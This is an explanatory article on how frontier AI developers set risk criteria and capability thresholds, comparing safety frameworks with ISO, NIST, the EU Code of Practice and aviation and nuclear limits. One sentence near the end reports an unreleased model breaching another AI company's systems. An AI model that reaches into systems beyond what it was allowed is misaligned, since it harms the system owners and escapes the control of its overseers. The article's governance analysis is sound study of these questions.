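# Risk criteria and deployment thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

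## What risk criteria, deployment thresholds and safety frameworks are

A risk criterion is a standard, set in advance, that an organisation uses to judge how much a risk matters. Companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, publish their risk criteria in policies generally called safety frameworks. Most of these frameworks express the criteria as thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company must add protections or hold back deployment. Deployment here means making a model available for use, either to customers and the public (external deployment) or only to the developer's own staff (internal deployment).

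Google's preview release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 illustrates what risk criteria are for. According to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Google reported that the model had become materially better at cyber attack tasks. The worry was that it could help with high-impact attacks enough to cut an attacker's costs to a tenth or less. In the model card, the document that a developer publishes to describe a model, Google wrote that performance had passed its "early warning alert threshold", which is set below the level that would itself be the problem.

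Someone who knows only that the model set off the alert could defend releasing it, releasing it with closer monitoring, or holding it back for months. To choose between these, Google needs to decide how much extra help to attackers is too much. It needs to decide this early, because a company that sets its limit when its product is finished and competitors are shipping theirs has an obvious reason to pick a limit that the product meets. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says more mildly that without predefined thresholds, decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc.

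### The steps of risk management

ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), is the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for managing risk. It sets out the steps in a fixed order: context and criteria, identification, analysis, evaluation, treatment, and then monitoring and review. As a simple example, suppose a sports club puts on five fireworks displays a year to raise money. The spectators stand in a field, and a row of houses backs onto it.

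The club starts with context and criteria. It writes down what it wants to do, where, who could get hurt, and how much of that risk it will take. This is where the criterion enters, before anyone has looked at a single firework. ISO's vocabulary standard, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged, defines risk criteria as "terms of reference against which the significance of risk is evaluated". That is broad enough to cover a slogan, so three narrower terms do most of the work:

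- Risk appetite is the amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its objectives. The club will happily gamble its ticket money on the weather. It is much less willing to gamble with the neighbours' roofs.
- Risk tolerance is the most risk the organisation will accept, ideally given as a severity of harm and a probability. The club might accept at most one chance in 1,000 per year that its fireworks seriously injure somebody.
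- A risk threshold is a limit stated directly as risk, which the club can hold against a particular decision. With five equally dangerous displays a year, its tolerance works out at about one chance in 5,000 of a serious injury per display.

ISO defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the residual risk", with no mention of a maximum. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, a maximum with a probability and a severity attached. The stricter definition is justified because a company that never states its tolerance still has one, implied by the protections it chooses, but outsiders then have a hard time examining it.

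The next step is identification, which means finding and describing what could go wrong. For example, a mortar could tip over and fire into the crowd, or burning debris could land on a roof. ISO's standards give advice on how to draw up a list of risks but don't provide one. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared company frameworks with the ISO standards step by step and found that companies mostly start from a predefined set of risks, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or with cyber attacks. A risk that nobody has listed never gets compared with the criteria.

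Analysis then means estimating how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. The club has no accident record for this field, and a few volunteers cannot observe a one-in-5,000 chance. So it instead measures the diameter of the shells, which anyone can do with a ruler, and allows none wider than 75 millimetres unless the crowd stands 100 metres back.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must apply stated safeguards or halt a model's release. It is used in place of a risk threshold because nobody can yet measure risk well. According to the Frontier Model Forum, aviation regulators can set limits on risk itself because they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail, whereas frontier AI has little history and may fail in unprecedented ways. Capabilities are easier to test. The computing power used in training is easier still to measure, but it is a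 worse guide to danger, since small models can be harmful and large ones benign. Capability tests do, however, leave out the context that helps determine risk. A model gets the same score on a hacking test whether or not hospitals have patched their software, even though patching affects how much harm the model could do.

Once the club has an estimate, it evaluates the risk, using its criterion for the first time. In the ISO sense, evaluation means comparing the results of the analysis with the criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable or tolerable. The club may then go ahead, keep its existing precautions, look for further ones, or decide that it needs more information first.

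The word "evaluation" causes confusion because in AI it usually means a test of what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these model evaluations belong to risk analysis, the step before risk evaluation. For example, a model evaluation might show that a model completes seven out of ten hacking exercises. The company evaluates the risk when it decides whether that result is more than it can accept, which the score alone can't determine. In the frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues read, companies tended not to explain how a test result translates into the likelihood or severity of real harm.

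If the risk is too high, the club treats it with safeguards, which are measures that lower the probability or severity of harm. The club can use smaller shells, move the crowd back or hose down the roofs. An AI developer can monitor usage, restrict access or protect the model against theft. The risk that remains is the residual risk, and the club has to compare it with the criterion too. Suppose the first estimate was one chance in 1,000 per display, and moving the crowd back lowers it to one in 8,000. The display now meets the limit of one in 5,000. If the new estimate were one in 3,000, the club would need another safeguard or would have to cancel.

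So the club uses the same criterion at least twice. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises people who write safety standards, describes this loop explicitly. It was less common among AI developers, although Ziosi and colleagues found it in Microsoft's 2025 framework. The second comparison is also easy to get wrong. In its vocabulary, ISO notes that controls do not always have the effect people assume and that residual risk can contain risks nobody has identified. The figure of one in 8,000 does not account for the fence falling over or for dangers the club never thought of.

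The last step is review, when the club looks at its near misses and the two houses built since it set the rule, and asks whether the rule still fits. For AI, review interferes with the first step, setting objectives, more than this order suggests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that frontier systems change so much that a developer may not know enough at the outset to set its objectives with confidence, and that later findings keep feeding back into them. Some revision is therefore legitimate, but a company that relaxes its criteria because a product needs to ship will also call it revision, and the two can look alike from outside.

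### Safety frameworks and where they came from

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. According to Stelling and colleagues, the document is meant both to set out the company's practices and to justify the belief that they keep risk at an acceptable level. Frameworks now typically include processes for finding and assessing risks, thresholds, safeguards, conditions for pausing, and some account of who decides. Developers use different names for them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework.

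The first safety frameworks date from 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) notes that the government had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before its international AI safety summit on 1 and 2 November. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first versions of their frameworks that year, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) treats these three as the most prominent examples.

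METR, an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, compared the three frameworks in an early edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's safeguards were not good enough. On oversight by boards or third parties, the developers said only that they intended to explore it.

At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to a common set of voluntary commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025. The first sixteen included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China.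 Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France.

The central promise in AGORA's archived copy of the commitments (2024) is that signatories will set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promise to explain how they chose these thresholds and to give examples of situations that would exceed them. They may develop and deploy a model further only if they assess that residual risk would stay below the thresholds. In the extreme, they promise not to develop or deploy it at all "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds".

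This follows the basic risk management process of setting a criterion and then comparing residual risk with it. Signatories have latitude, though, because they choose the thresholds and assess the residual risk themselves. They could define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as someone could tell whether a model had breached it. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*.

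Stelling and colleagues counted twelve published frameworks by late 2025, including Anthropic's, which predates the Seoul summit. Most of the companies used capability thresholds but structured them differently. In the 2025 versions that Ziosi and colleagues examined, OpenAI used two tiers, "high" and "critical", while Amazon had a single threshold for each type of risk. Meta tied its thresholds to three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. Anthropic had a series of "AI Safety Levels", each with its own set of protections, modelled loosely on the American rules for handling dangerous biological material. That made Anthropic one of the more forthcoming companies. The signatories had promised in Seoul to explain how they decided on their thresholds, but that explanation was mostly missing, and nobody could tell whether one company's upper tier represented the same amount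 of risk as another's.

Safety frameworks have since become part of regulation. Under the EU's AI Act, developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice that commits them to having a framework. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one.

### Risks to the organisation and risks to other people

The ISO vocabulary fits AI frameworks fairly well, but it was written for a different purpose. Its stated scope is the "management of risks faced by organizations", and it defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. ISO recommends ISO 31000 to organisations as a way to make them more likely to achieve their goals. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, are about severe risks posed by a model. If a terrorist group makes a pathogen with a model's help, most of the people who die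 will have had no dealings with the developer.

Safety engineers use a separate definition of risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it in terms of the probability and severity of harm to people. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues therefore take their sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but give priority to Guide 51 for the content.

The choice of definition changes what counts as treating a risk. ISO's vocabulary counts insurance as a way of sharing risk, which is a form of treatment. A fully insured sports club has therefore treated its risk, even if a fire there could still burn the roof of the house next door. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues leave out risk transfer and risk acceptance because neither reduces the harm. The same problem affects methods for setting a limit on risk. One established technique sets the limit at the amount of risk an organisation can carry without endangering its own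 stability. That is sensible when a company is risking its shareholders' money, but a large company could survive accidents that the public would never have agreed to.

ISO's vocabulary treats the failure to take an opportunity as a source of risk, so for a developer with a finished model, delay counts as a source of risk, as misuse does. Under Guide 51's definition, lost revenue isn't harm, so a company can't use it to argue that a dangerous model is less risky than it looks.

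The enterprise standard can also be used to protect outsiders, because ISO's vocabulary does not confine objectives to profit. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists health, safety and the environment among the possible goals, and it relates objectives to the needs of all relevant interested parties, a term that covers anyone a decision affects. A developer can therefore make it an objective that its models kill nobody, and then follow the ordinary process. But the protection of outsiders then depends on the developer having adopted that objective and ranked it above the others. Similarly, the sports club's neighbours carry part of the risk but have a say in the criterion only if the club asks them. The Seoul signatories did undertake to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate".

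## Writing a risk criterion that meets the standards

Clause 6.3.4 of ISO 31000 lists, in less than a page, the decisions an organisation should make when it writes its own risk criteria, but the standard provides no sample criterion to copy. The clause is only guidance, so a company can work through the whole list and still accept a level of risk that would appal people outside the company. The list is still useful because a vague criterion usually omits at least one of these decisions.

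### Clause 6.3.4, item by item

The clause begins with the amount and type of risk that the organisation may or may not take, relative to its objectives. In the sports club's limit, one chance in 1,000 a year is the amount and serious injury is the type. The club may accept a much higher chance of scorched grass. A developer that promises to avoid "catastrophic risks" has loosely named a type but given no amount.

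Under the same clause, criteria should fit the activity, match the organisation's values, resources and stated policies, and take account of its obligations and the views of stakeholders (for the club, the whole street). The clause then lists seven things to consider.

One factor to consider when writing a risk criterion is the kind of uncertainty the organisation faces. A club planning a fireworks display can't know beforehand which way the wind will blow on the night. It also doesn't know how often its mortars tip over, but it might be able to find out from the manufacturer. AI developers face both kinds of uncertainty. Repeating a test averages out chance variation in the results, but it can't show whether the testers found the instructions that bring out the model's full ability.

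The organisation should also decide how to define and measure consequences and likelihood. "Serious injury", for example, could mean a night in hospital or the loss of an eye. Likelihood is harder to define because ISO 31000 allows it to be expressed as a probability, a frequency or a general description, and to be judged subjectively as well as measured. If two people call an accident "unlikely", one may mean a chance of one in ten and the other one in 10,000, and they may not notice the difference until they disagree about a launch.

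Writers of risk criteria can easily overlook time. A limit of one in 1,000 per year allows a chance of almost 1% over ten years. A criterion for a model also has to specify when the period starts (at public release, or on the first day that staff use it) and when it ends, given that a stolen copy keeps working after the developer has retired the original. People also find better ways to use a model after its release, so a risk estimate can go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

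Two further items are consistent measurement and the method for determining the level of risk. If a developer gives last year's model one attempt at each hacking exercise and this year's model ten, the scores aren't comparable. To determine the level of risk, the developer also needs a rule for combining consequence with likelihood. If the rule is to multiply them, a one-in-100 chance of killing ten people and a one-in-100,000 chance of killing 10,000 both come to 0.1 expected deaths. Many people would still think the risk of the larger disaster worse, and a developer that agrees has to write down a rule that ranks it higher.

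A risk criterion should also account for combinations and sequences of risks. If a developer accepts a yearly chance of one in 1,000 for each of four independent catastrophes, the yearly chance of at least one is about one in 250. Sequences can be worse, since one failure may lead to another. For example, a model that helps criminals break into a laboratory's network also makes it easier for them to steal the laboratory's information about pathogens.

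The last item is the organisation's capacity, which the clause doesn't define. It could mean how large a loss the organisation can survive or how large an emergency it can handle. On the second reading, a club with six volunteers and two fire extinguishers should accept less risk than one with a fire engine standing by.

DIN, the German standards body, lists a project to revise ISO 31000 that began in October 2024. According to Serbia's standards institute, the comment period on the committee draft closed on 1 March 2026. ISO's project page still listed the third edition as under development in June 2026, so the clause described here is from the 2018 edition.

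### Whose tolerance counts

ISO 31000 does not require an organization to drop an activity whose risk fails its criterion. Dropping the activity is one option for treating the risk, but others include retaining the risk "by informed decision" and even increasing it to pursue an opportunity. If no treatment reduces the risk enough, the advice is to record it and keep it under review.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014), the guide for writers of safety standards, defines tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. The club's committee can therefore be wrong about what is tolerable, even though it can't be wrong about its own risk appetite. If people in towns like this one no longer accept one serious firework injury per thousand club-years, the club's limit is too loose, even if the committee sincerely accepts that risk.

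Society's values are hard to determine. A club that buys fireworks can rely on product standards, whose writers have already debated how much danger is tolerable. Developers of frontier models have few such standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, points out that existing AI standards mostly address narrow systems built for one task. A developer that adopts Guide 51's definition must therefore either guess what the public would tolerate or ask. Even so, the definition means that a developer cannot answer a claim that a risk is intolerable by saying that the risk is within its own risk appetite.

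Large companies often take their risk vocabulary from a third source, COSO, a committee of American accounting and auditing bodies. Its *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) uses "risk appetite" in much the same sense as ISO. COSO's main addition is to consider appetite when choosing a strategy. For example, a developer might have very little appetite for misuse risk but plan to publish its model for anyone to download. Under COSO's approach, managers should notice this conflict while choosing the plan, well before the model is finished. COSO also distinguishes appetite from capacity, the most risk an organisation could absorb, so that a company doesn't assume it should accept every risk it could survive.

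COSO's use of "tolerance" can mislead, though, because a safety engineer who hears that a model is "within tolerance" will take it to mean something else. COSO means the acceptable variation in performance around a business objective. If the objective is to launch in June and the company can accept August, a July launch is within tolerance.

### What the AI standards add

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies ISO 31000 to AI, largely by following its clauses and adding notes. According to the notes on criteria, organisations should look for uncertainty in every part of a system, including the data and the people who labelled it, and keep checking that their measurement methods still suit a fast-moving technology. They should also consider their own knowledge of AI and their ability to limit harm when deciding their risk appetite. According to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, the standard's list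 of stakeholders runs from customers and suppliers to affected communities and society at large.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, and companies can obtain a certificate for meeting them. An organisation must have AI risk criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks, and must use them when it assesses and treats risk. It must also assess what its systems could do to individuals, groups and societies, which partly makes up for the inward focus of ISO 31000. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk, so a certificate shows that a company has criteria but gives little information about how strict they are.

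The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also expressly declines to prescribe a level of risk tolerance. Its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) follows ISO's definition of the term but leaves each organisation to determine and document its own level, because tolerance depends on the application and on laws, policies and norms, which change over time.

NIST specifies when an organisation should decide whether to proceed with a system. Once the organisation has mapped the system's context and likely effects, it should know enough to make an initial go or no-go decision about designing, developing or deploying it. It decides again once it has measurements. NIST says more firmly that if a system presents unacceptable risk, for instance because severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until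 the organisation can manage the risk. But the organisation decides what counts as unacceptable, so it also decides when this guidance applies.

NIST's decision not to set a risk limit makes sense for a framework that covers both film recommendations and hospital triage, which could hardly share one. It is harder to defend for the worst risks from frontier models. An epidemic is just as deadly whichever company's model helped to start it, so companies' differing objectives are a poor reason to allow them different probabilities of contributing to one.

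### Commitment 4 of the EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025; final version dated 10 July 2025) attaches a clear consequence to failing a criterion. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code on severe, large-scale risks, which the AI Act calls systemic. Commitment 4 in that chapter covers how a developer decides whether such risks are acceptable.

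A signatory starts by writing acceptance criteria into its safety framework. For each risk it has identified, it defines tiers based on what a model can do. It may add other measures, such as risk estimates or the model's propensities (how it tends to behave). The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. A signatory may use another kind of criterion where tiers don't suit the risk, but not for the four risks the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

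The signatory then describes how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and justifies its claim that this keeps both acceptable. Tiers describe abilities, but another part of the chapter requires the signatory to estimate the probability and severity of harm, so it must use the justification to connect the two. The estimate can be crude, and the examples given include a one-word score such as "moderate".

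The signatory has to include a safety margin when it applies its criteria. For example, if a company thinks a model would be too dangerous if it could complete eight of the ten stages of a simulated attack, it might set its limit at five. The margin has to allow for changes in the source of the risk (better tools from users may let the model complete another stage after release), errors in assessment (testers may have missed a stage that a determined attacker would find), and safeguards that fail or are bypassed. The Commission's text requires only an "appropriate" margin, so the company chooses the size, but it has to set out its margins in the model report it sends to the AI Office.

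A signatory may proceed with development, release or use only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, before proceeding, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again. The same duty applies when the signatory can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. ISO 31000, by contrast, would allow the signatory to record the risk and continue.

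Companies still choose the level of risk they accept. Signatories may update their frameworks, and the chapter doesn't prohibit changes just before a launch. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, therefore slightly overstates the benefit of fixing the criteria in advance when it argues that doing so at least prevents a provider from adjusting its tolerance as a deployment decision approaches. The Code does require every update to include a date, a version number and an account of how and why the text changed.

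### OpenAI's framework against the ISO list

The comparison below shows how closely a current document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, follows ISO 31000. OpenAI wrote it to meet California's frontier AI law and the EU Code. It lists ISO 42001 and the NIST framework as influences but does not name ISO 31000, which OpenAI never claimed to follow. For the EU, the document is a public summary of a fuller framework, and OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework may fill some of the gaps.

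| ISO 31000 item | What the document contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and type of risk | Four types: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control. Refers to "acceptable levels" but gives none | In part |
| Obligations and stakeholder views | Lists the laws it serves. OpenAI "may" seek input from experts and other stakeholders | In part |
| Kinds of uncertainty | Treats a one-time test of ability as a lower bound; admits that methods for manipulation are at an early stage and that nuclear risk needs classified work | Filled |
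| Consequences and likelihood | Severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. No unit or scale for likelihood | In part |
| Time | Foreseeable conditions that would undo a decision. No period over which to count the likelihood of harm | In part |
| Consistent measurement | Test scores fixed beforehand that suggest a new tier. The final call is a "holistic judgment" | In part |
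| Determining the level of risk | Three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, and none for manipulation. No rule for combining a tier with safeguards | In part |
| Combinations and sequences | Nothing | Open |
| Capacity | Response teams and an incident plan, with no link to how much risk to accept | Open |
| Review and amendment | Assessment at least every 12 months; material changes published with reasons within 30 days | Filled |

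OpenAI's document is strongest in how it specifies consequences and handles uncertainty. The consequences are concrete enough for a reader to check, such as whether an incident killed more than 50 people. OpenAI also writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence, which in practice provides a safety margin.

Under the central rule of OpenAI's framework, if a model's residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy it unless further safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently. The rule has the right form, but it is weaker than it looks because the framework never states which levels are acceptable. The tiers don't resolve this. For example, a model in the highest cyber tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, but a reader can't tell whether OpenAI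 would release such a model, or with which protections.

OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before it. That may well be true, since influence campaigns depend on what people do with a model. But the Code requires measurable tiers for four risks, including manipulation, and the public summary has none for manipulation. The version that goes to the AI Office may contain them.

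Some of this may change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after finding that its upcoming model Astra might have reached a critical threshold for cyber capabilities and after another unreleased model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. If that threshold corresponds to the highest cyber tier in the May document and Astra has reached it, OpenAI would also need to add a higher tier, because the Code requires one that the model has not yet reached.

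### Where AI practice departs from the standards

OpenAI's gaps are common. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues looked for unsolved problems at each stage of risk management and sorted them by whether experts disagree, companies fall short of a method everyone accepts, or AI practice conflicts with established risk management.

Using capability thresholds as acceptance criteria conflicts with practice in safety-critical industries, which state such criteria as the severity and likelihood of harm in a particular setting. A company that can't point to a specific accident a safeguard should prevent struggles to show why it chose that safeguard or how strong it needs to be. Capability thresholds also work poorly for risks that test performance doesn't reveal, such as harm to fundamental rights.

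The EU Code leaves this conflict unresolved. It requires tiers defined by capability and allows, but does not require, risk estimates alongside them. That is probably a reasonable compromise, given how poorly anyone can measure these risks. But a company can satisfy the wording on tiers and still fall far short of what a safety engineer would call an acceptance criterion.

Another conflict concerns overall risk. Established methods for adding up risks include weighted sums and methods that allow for one risk affecting another, but developers mostly judge risks one at a time and don't state the total. Nobody has a convincing way to add a billion dollars of cyber damage to eroded trust in elections. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. The Code therefore requires a judgement of overall risk that researchers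 haven't worked out how to make.

Companies also lack criteria for choosing between options such as releasing a model now, restricting access to it or waiting. Some frameworks from 2025 refer to weighing risks against benefits, but cost-benefit analysis works poorly under deep uncertainty and for harms that are hard to price. Climate and disaster planners sometimes test each option against many possible futures and prefer one that does tolerably well in most of them, but this technique is largely untested for frontier AI.

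Companies also apply their thresholds in different ways and often leave out safety margins. These are failures of execution that can be fixed without new science.

### A test for a well-formed criterion

A criterion is well formed if two people who want opposite outcomes could apply it to the same evidence and reach the same answer. One of them wants to ship the model and the other wants to stop it, so each will look for a gap in the wording. Most of the gaps show up under these questions:

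- Which harm does it cover, and how bad does the harm have to be?
- How likely may the harm be, in a unit that both people understand?
- Over what period does that likelihood apply?
- Does it cover one model or all of the company's models, and one risk or several together?
- Does it apply before safeguards, after them, or both?
- Who makes the estimate, by what method, and which way do doubtful cases go?
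- What must the company do if the answer is no?
- Did the company fix it before seeing the results, with reasons that outsiders can read?

The criterion "We will not deploy a model whose risks are unacceptable" fails nearly all of these standards. It says what happens if the risks are unacceptable, but no evidence could force anyone to conclude that they are. A better version might read: "In any calendar year, the probability that our models, taken together and with safeguards in place, materially contribute to a biological attack killing more than 50 people must stay below X. We use the upper end of our risk team's published estimate. If that figure is above X, we do not release the new model, and we restrict or withdraw existing ones until it falls below X."

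The objection to stating a probability in the criterion is that nobody can estimate it well, and that a number will make a guess look like a measurement. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues warn of this false precision. It is a good reason to publish a wide range and use the high end, but a weaker reason to go back to "unacceptable", which still relies on a guess without stating it. The numerical version still contains an X, and none of the standards gives a value for it.

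## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Aviation and nuclear regulators have for decades used specific numbers where that criterion has an X. The numbers don't transfer directly to AI, since a language model has no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour. The methods for setting them are more useful, and they involve a good deal of rough judgement.

### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs, advises manufacturers in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) that each catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight-hour, or less. "Catastrophic" means the failure would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Less serious failures may happen more often, at about one in 10 million per flight-hour for a failure that could seriously injure or kill a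 few people, and one in 100,000 for one that causes physical distress and perhaps injuries.

The limit of one in a billion per flight-hour goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight-hours. It roughly estimated that hazards in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these, so it limited all such hazards together to one in 10 million. Checking every hazard against a shared total was onerous, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, or one in a billion. The limit therefore applies to a single type of failure, and a whole aircraft may carry up to 100 times as much risk.

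None of those inputs was exact. The FAA has kept the resulting limit because aircraft designed to meet it have proved acceptably safe in service. That record is a good reason to keep an old limit, but an industry choosing its first limit has no such record.

The FAA is also wary of relying on the number, writing that it isn't a goal for the accident rate and that meeting it does not prove a design safe. A single failure must not cause a catastrophe, almost regardless of its calculated probability. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, a low calculated probability does not make it acceptable.

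In some cases the FAA does not rely on probability. It exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment from the numerical rule because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine the odds, and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, manufacturers can use "development assurance", a disciplined process for catching design errors that becomes more rigorous as the possible consequences get worse. Capability thresholds with matching safeguards resemble these exceptions more than the one-in-a-billion rule.

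### Two limits in nuclear power

Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE (1988) responded with a document, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still builds on HSE's framework.

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, reproduces two limits on the risk of death for a member of the public. Risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and risk below 1 in 1,000,000 a year is broadly acceptable. The upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000 a year.

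The main argument for setting similar limits in AI comes from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper quotes the two public limits per plant-year, but ONR's own text applies them to one person's risk per year, and the general framework covers risk from all sources, including those other than radiation. With a limit per plant, somebody living near three plants could face three times as much risk as the regulator intended.

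Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which means adding protections until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The word "grossly" tilts the test towards safety, since the operator must still add a measure that costs slightly more than it is worth. If the sports club's fireworks fell between the limits, its volunteers would have to hose down the neighbours' roofs, which takes an hour and some water, but they wouldn't have to pay for new roofs.

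The legal duty is the ALARP one, which comes from a 1974 Act. ONR uses the two limits mainly to decide where its inspectors should look. An old plant above the upper limit may keep running if its operator has a plan to reduce the risk and shows that no improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term. Otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting it down. If a credible estimate puts the risk below the lower limit, inspectors stop pressing for improvements.

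ONR (2026), a consultation document, proposes to replace "numerical targets" with "risk indicators" and to rename the lower limit from "basic safety objective" to "regulatory focus level". The new name should make it harder to mistake the lower limit for a goal. The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

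Critics quoted by Koessler and colleagues say ALARP is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. The charge of vagueness has some support, because more than fifty years after the Act, the British government issued nine principles on how to apply ALARP and a related environmental test in the nuclear sector (ONR, *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles*, 2026).

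ALARP would still fix a weakness in thresholds for AI. If a model scores just below a capability threshold, the developer's framework may not require any further safeguards, even one that would cost almost nothing. ALARP would require the developer to add that safeguard. The rule would be hard to apply to expensive safeguards, because judging whether a cost is disproportionate requires some idea of how much risk the safeguard removes.

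### Why larger disasters get stricter limits

A limit on each person's risk is not enough for a technology that people use worldwide. If the technology exposed each of 8 billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, it would kill about 8,000 people a year. The limit also treats 8,000 separate fatal accidents a year the same as one disaster every ten years that kills 80,000.

Many regulators therefore set a separate limit for societal risk, meaning the risk that one event kills many people. For accidents at a nuclear site that kill 100 or more, ONR's upper level is 1 in 100,000 a year and its lower level is 1 in 10 million. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), which the new draft will replace, gives the same two figures and explains that the death toll also stands in for other effects of a major accident, such as environmental damage and clean-up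 costs. The calculation includes deaths over the following 100 years, but only among people in the UK. An AI developer could hardly justify counting deaths in only one country, since its customers and their possible victims may be anywhere.

Other regulators limit how often accidents of each size may happen and draw these limits as a line on an F/N diagram. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. An activity fails if its curve rises above the line.

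The slope of the line reflects how much worse the regulator thinks large disasters are. If the permitted frequency falls tenfold whenever the death toll rises tenfold, the product of deaths and probability stays constant. The Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues describe is stricter. It allows a probability of 10⁻⁵/N² a year for an accident that kills 10 × N people:

- 10 deaths: 1 in 100,000 a year
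- 100 deaths: 1 in 10 million a year
- 1,000 deaths: 1 in a billion a year

Multiplying deaths by probability gives 0.0001 expected deaths a year for the smallest of these accidents and 0.000001 for the largest, so the rule allows a hundred times fewer expected deaths from the largest accidents. Someone who values every life equally might object that this means spending more to prevent a death in a large accident than in a small one. The usual answer is that a large disaster does damage beyond the death toll, such as by overwhelming hospitals or destroying a community. That answer seems stronger for an engineered epidemic than for a plane crash.

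Regulators agree much less about societal risk than about individual risk, where many use a limit of one in a million a year. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the acceptable probability ranged from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion. The looser figure came from British rules on transporting dangerous substances and the stricter one from Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. Some of the gap may come from differences in what each limit covers. Even so, two developers that each copied an established industry could choose limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

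### Choosing the number

Most regulators nonetheless appear to have copied, according to Koessler and colleagues, who also describe two other methods. One is to look at the risks people already accept, for example when they drive. American nuclear regulators did something similar when they compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor in generating electricity. The drawback for AI is that people choose to drive and benefit from it, whereas the victims of a cyber attack may never have used the model that helped the attackers.

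The remaining method is cost-benefit analysis, which few regulators have done systematically. Shipping regulators are an exception. They calculated the revenue per death in aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, using company revenue as the measure of benefit. They then applied the same ratio to ships. If aviation earned $2 billion for every death (an invented figure), a shipping business that earns $200 million a year would be allowed one death every ten years.

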